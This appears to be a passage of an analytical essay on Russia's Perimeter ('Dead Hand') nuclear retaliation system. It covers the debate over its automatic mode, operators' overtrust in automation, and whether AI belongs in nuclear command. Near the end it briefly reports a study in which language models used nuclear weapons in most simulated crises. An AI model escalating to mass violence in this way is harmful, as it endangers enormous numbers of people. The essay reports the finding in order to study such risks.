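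### Khalin's two modes

Khalin helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component for it. According to Khodorkovsky, Khalin has written quite openly about the system in *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the missile forces. In one article he wrote that Russia's leadership now had virtually reliable technical means of retaliating "both in automated and in automatic mode", in Podvig's translation from the Russian. In 2026 Khalin wrote of a "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

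"Automatic" and "automated" mean much the same thing in ordinary English, and Podvig himself, a few paragraphs before quoting Khalin, uses "automated" for a system that needs no further human input. But Khalin's sentence contrasts the two words, and one would be redundant unless the automatic mode needed no final order from an officer.

Khalin described a technical capability, which is less than some of the coverage implied. He did not say that Russia keeps the system in automatic mode or that its leaders have decided to use it. According to Khodorkovsky, they would first have to switch that mode on. The phrases that Khodorkovsky, Podvig and The Insider quote also leave out what the conditions are and how instruments would establish that they had been met.

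He had some reason to exaggerate, since he was telling old colleagues about a project he had helped lead. But he was in a position to know, and he published the claim under his own name. The similar claims by Korobushin and Katayev survive only in Hines's notes.

### What Podvig wrote in 2006 and in 2026

Podvig did not dispute what Khalin wrote, but replied that this was "not an entirely new capability" because it had also existed in the 1980s. He added that the difference between the two modes is small at a reserve command post.

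He had been more categorical in 2006, when he wrote in a post about the Belyakov memorandum that the Soviet Union never built a fully automated system. He also wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", as The Insider recalled in its report on the new investigation.

Part of the difference is a matter of subject. In 2006 he was writing about Perimeter in the strict sense, the rockets that carry an order, and in 2026 about a command post that can issue one. A relay can lack any automatic response while the post that feeds it has one. His book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* makes a similar distinction. In its account, planners considered a version in which the command rockets, once the system had been activated, would launch by themselves unless a stop order arrived within a set time. They gave it up because they might be unable to stop it, and the version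 that entered service launched its rockets only on a human order from a central or reserve command post. (The timer mode in Rossiyskaya Gazeta closely resembles the version that the planners gave up.)

The change of subject does not fully explain the difference. "Never built" is a stronger claim than Podvig's current one, that the Soviet Union did not operate the system in automatic mode. The two claims are consistent only if the rules of the 1980s made automatic operation possible but no one had built it. Once a reserve post had a list of conditions and permission to act on them, an engineer could in principle have wired the last indicator light to the launch circuit. Podvig seems to mean something like this, since he writes that the algorithm made automatic operation possible "in principle", but he cites no document showing that anyone installed the wiring.

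Whether Khalin was describing anything new therefore depends on which of the men Hines interviewed were right. If Korobushin and Katayev were right, a working trigger existed by the early 1990s at the latest, and the rebuilt bunker has a modern version of it. If Danilevich and Surikov were right, the trigger never entered service. The idea would still be as old as Podvig says, but the equipment Khalin described may be the first to make it work.

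## Does Perimeter show a readiness to automate nuclear retaliation?

Khalin wrote about what the rebuilt equipment can do, not about whether Russia's leaders would ever let it give the final order. Analysts have mostly tried to infer the leaders' intentions from the system's design and history.

### Machines or officers

The most alarming answer is that Moscow is willing to leave retaliation to machines, a view that Blair was the first to support publicly, in 1993. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green make a more careful case in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They say a person in the bunker still takes the final decision, but they see Perimeter as a sign that some countries weigh the risks of automation differently. They attribute this to insecurity. A state that fears losing its missiles or command posts in a first strike may think automation is worth the risk of accidents, while a state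 confident that its forces would survive has little to gain from it.

The Soviet fear of decapitation fits this theory, and Khalin's automatic mode is the best evidence that Russia has since gone further than the Soviet Union did. But the theory doesn't easily explain the early 1980s. Horowitz and colleagues date the peak of Soviet fear to 1983, and by about then designers could offer an automatic trigger. If Danilevich and Surikov told Hines the truth, the military leadership still rejected it. The Soviet Union built the command missiles and the bunker out of fear, but that fear was apparently not enough to make it remove the last officer from the system.

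Other writers count Perimeter as delegation to officers, and some count it as both automation and delegation. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) define an automated launch system as one that, once turned on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. Their abstract names the Soviet Union as a country that deployed one, but the system their introduction describes hands launch authority to an official in a bunker, so it does not meet their definition. The evidence better supports their later account, which lists the Dead Hand as an example of giving authority to lower-level commanders, alongside the American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan who did the same in various circumstances.

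The American comparison holds up fairly well, because the conditions Blair described for American pre-delegation closely resemble those that a Soviet reserve command post had to confirm. The Soviet arrangement was stricter in that the reserve post received its authority only when the leaders sent the preliminary command. But it was also looser if Thompson was right that the person on duty might be a junior officer of 25.

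The US Air Force also had command missiles until 1991. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put radio transmitters on Minuteman missiles to broadcast orders in flight. Crews who heard the broadcast would still have had to launch their own missiles, whereas Perimeter's signal launches silo-based missiles without their crews. Horowitz and colleagues mention another parallel, a Strategic Air Command control system that went into service in 1968. A person had to start it, but it could then transmit the order even if an attack destroyed the command centres.

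So advance authority and rockets that relay orders were not unique to Moscow. But the comparison covers only what the Soviet Union put into service in the 1980s, not Khalin's automatic mode. A refusal some forty years old is also weak evidence of what today's leaders would do.

### Whether certain revenge makes leaders patient

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, the two insiders who spoke to Thompson, gave a third explanation, that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who receives a doubtful alarm might fire at once and start a war over a computer fault, or wait and be killed before he has ordered anything. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he has much less reason to fire at once.

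Horowitz and colleagues use this argument to explain why the Soviet Union would keep a deterrent secret. If the system was meant to influence the Soviet leadership, secrecy did not make it less effective.

The secrecy is poor evidence for the restraint argument. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never even tried to explain to the United States that it generally preferred to absorb an attack before retaliating, though this would have been reassuring. It seems to have kept quiet about nuclear command out of habit. The secrecy also created a risk that the restraint argument leaves out. American planners who did not know about Perimeter could go on believing that killing the Soviet leadership might prevent retaliation, and this was the attack that Soviet leaders feared most.

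It is unclear whether an announcement would have helped. The Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met with considerable scepticism. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is also hard to demonstrate because it consists largely of software. They compare a state in this position to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver does not know that the car is out of control.

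The restraint argument also depends on leaders trusting the system. Neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov belonged to the leadership, so they were better placed to describe the designers' hopes than how a General Secretary would have felt during a nuclear alert. The best test of the argument is probably Yesin's 2018 warning that Russia might have to plan on striking first, even with Perimeter in working order. Perimeter can reassure leaders who fear being killed before they can order retaliation, but not leaders who fear losing the missiles they would retaliate with.

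Podvig argues that Soviet leaders in the 1970s were under no pressure to "use or lose" their weapons, since they expected enough launchers to survive for the modest retaliation they had planned. On this view, the whole plan allowed them to wait, and Perimeter closed one gap in it. But they had to send the preliminary command before waiting, and Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it was not especially high, because it launched nothing. Perimeter may therefore make it easier both to wait and to take the first step towards launching.

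### The officer and the red light

In his 2026 post, Podvig questions whether the dispute over whether a person or a circuit takes the final step matters much. Once the reserve post's conditions are met, an officer in the mountain might see a red light and turn a key, or a wire might carry the signal directly to the key's circuit. The result is the same if the officer simply follows the rules.

He thinks the automation to worry about comes earlier, when Russia assesses early-warning data and issues the preliminary command, and when the United States assesses warnings. Computers already do much of this work, and the people who check them may also act automatically.

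There is good evidence that operators sometimes trust automated systems too much. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip put false counts of incoming missiles on American displays. The satellites and radars showed no attack, but bomber crews were still told to start their engines, and told again when the fault recurred three days later. Horowitz and colleagues cite the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003. The operators had the final decision in both cases, but Army investigators found that they worked in a culture of "trusting the system without question".

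Podvig acknowledges counterexamples, including one from Yarynich's book. In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction sent an order through the roughly thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. One division followed it and raised its readiness, but all the others recognised it as a mistake.

The case is weaker than it sounds in Podvig's 2026 post, which calls the order an "erroneous preliminary command". Podvig explains in a footnote to his 2025 paper that Yarynich used the term in a different sense. The order raised the alert level, as the General Staff might do in a crisis. It did not enable anyone to transmit a launch order, so ignoring it was a much less serious decision than ignoring a command that did. Podvig does not explain how the officers knew the order was a mistake. This matters because a habit of ignoring strange orders would be a serious fault in a real attack. The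 political scientist Scott Sagan calls this the always-never dilemma, because nuclear forces must always launch when properly ordered and never otherwise, and nobody can fully guarantee both.

Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of September 1983 is the more famous case. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike" and showed that the warning had the highest confidence rating. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at fifty-fifty and said he had a funny feeling in his gut. He doubted the warning because it showed only a small number of missiles, because a sudden attack seemed unlikely to him even in that tense autumn, and because the satellites had been in formal service for less than a year.

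Schwartz and Horowitz repeat the popular version of the Petrov incident, in which he chose not to pass the warning up the chain of command and the leadership might otherwise have ordered retaliation immediately. According to Podvig, the computer had already passed the alarm up, apparently to the General Staff, which received alarms fairly regularly. He adds that other command centres stood between Petrov and the leaders, and that somebody would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Petrov judged correctly, but he was correcting a message the computer had already sent, which is close to the situation Podvig worries about.

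The 1983 case also suggests that people caught Soviet errors partly because they distrusted their equipment. According to Podvig, operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and treated odd signals accordingly. Better equipment might have made them less careful. In flight simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe, people using very good but imperfect automation missed problems that the system did not flag, and trusted it over their own training. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that Petrov's screen should have reported what the satellite had measured, a flash, and left the interpretation to him.

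We can't infer much from either case about how an officer in a reserve post would act. The missile commanders and Petrov were working in peacetime and had many reasons to suspect a mistake. By the time an officer inside Kosvinsky Kamen had to decide, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command, Moscow would have gone silent and the instruments would indicate explosions. In a real attack he would have almost no grounds for doubt, and Podvig is probably right that he would behave much like the wire. Keeping the officer would matter most in the unlikely event that an accident looked like an attack after the leaders had sent the preliminary command. He might then hesitate, as Yarynich thought he himself might.

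The Soviet Union also built an example of the earlier kind of automation, a KGB computer program called VRYAN. It compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to show when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit data that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's assessments confirmed their fears. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher readiness. Although VRYAN could not launch weapons, its assessments could have helped persuade Soviet leaders to do so.

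### Perimeter in the debate over AI

Writers on artificial intelligence often cite Perimeter as a doomsday machine that was actually built. The best-known example is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin. It argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president six minutes or less to respond to an attack. It therefore proposed that the president decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and that an AI system detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised this as giving AI control over the launch button.

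The name is misleading. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say that their system would be far more than a dead man's switch, because it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the threat. The larger difference, which they do not dwell on, is timing. Their system is meant to respond in the short time available, so it would presumably act on warning of an attack, the approach that Soviet planners rejected. The alternative they discuss that is closest to the Soviet approach is to build a force that can absorb a first strike, and to decide on a response afterwards. They object that this would mean accepting many American deaths and rethinking the whole modernisation programme. They also cite Hoffman's book for the claim that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders gave the order, but leave out the three duty officers who, according to the same book, decide whether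 to launch.

In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed Lowther and McGiffin's premise that warning time was collapsing. He wrote that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, and that cruise missiles off the American coast were already a danger in the Cold War. He also doubted that AI could cope with a war. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go, but O'Brien argued that a Go player can always see where the stones are, while in a nuclear crisis the enemy feeds in false data and destroys sensors. He preferred mobile command posts, sealed instructions for submarine captains and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*,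 Lowther (2019) answered that the provocative title of his article with McGiffin was meant to draw readers to a neglected subject.

Schwartz and Horowitz examine a different use of automation, as a threat. An article in War on the Rocks calls the Dead Hand "a fundamentally defensive system" but warns that a state could use automation for offensive ends. To test this, they gave British members of parliament and two samples of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO to keep out. Some participants read an ambiguous threat and others an explicit nuclear threat, which in some versions an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more believable and more effective than ambiguous ones. Automation strengthened the threat on some measures in all three samples, though not consistently on the same ones. Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought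 automation made accidental nuclear use more likely.

The results suggest that a government might gain something by announcing an automatic system, as Belyakov wanted to do in 1985. But they reveal little about Perimeter, because Moscow kept it secret, and they come from people reading about an imaginary crisis.

### Is there any AI in Perimeter?

No public source shows that Perimeter uses machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that people wrote. The claim that it runs on AI dates back to at least 2017, when the technology blog Fanatical Futurist quoted a commentator named Khrolenko as saying that an autonomous command system "based on Artificial Intelligence (AI) software" would decide to retaliate if the General Staff did not answer. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's 2026 description is so similar that it probably comes from the same Russian articles.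 Neither publication offers evidence for the claim.

Part of the confusion is over what counts as AI. Horowitz and colleagues count systems that follow if-then rules as "first wave" AI, and Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also treats rules-based systems as one of the two kinds of AI relevant to nuclear decisions. In that broad sense, a circuit that checks for explosions and for a dead telephone line might qualify. Engadget's headline for *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Imbrie and Buchanan's 2021 book, said that the Soviets had once given an AI the job of mutually assured destruction. Most readers today will imagine something other than a rules-based circuit when they see a headline like that.

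A rule-based system follows its rules and fails in situations its designers did not foresee. A learning system can also learn the wrong pattern from its data, and there is no data from a real nuclear war to train it on. The automatic mode Khalin describes needs only the older, rule-based kind of system.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* concludes that an AI trained on the doctrines of the day might have launched nuclear weapons in Cold War crises, including the 1983 false alarm. For 1983, that depends on whose doctrine the AI had learned, because one that had faithfully learned the Soviet procedure would have waited for explosions before launching.

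In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. He argues that fear of AI launching missiles has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. Podvig reached a similar view from the Soviet evidence.

### What governments have said about human control

Russian officials and military writers have mostly said that people will stay in charge. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveyed the debate, largely from Russian military journals. Knowt's study notes on that survey, *Russian thinking on AI integration*, describe a strong consensus among Russian military scholars that AI should never exclude people from the control of nuclear weapons. According to the notes,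 Karakayev called the system for delivering combat orders automated but not automatic, and rejected the idea that AI would replace officers on duty.

Study notes are a weak source for a serving commander's words, but the distinction is the same one Khalin later used, and the two men seem to disagree. Karakayev may have been describing how orders travel through the missile forces, while Khalin was describing a reserve post that can originate them. Or the equipment may have changed, since Karakayev spoke no later than 2023, and Andreyev says the rebuilt bunker went on combat duty that year.

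The United States and China went further in public in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to that statement. China's incentives are mixed, however. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing heavily in AI to help its forces recognise an attack sooner.

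A promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons might not rule out an automatic launch. A government could argue that its leaders exercised that control when they sent the preliminary command and switched on the automatic mode, even if nobody made a further decision before launch. The promise would also allow computers to assess the warning on which leaders would act.
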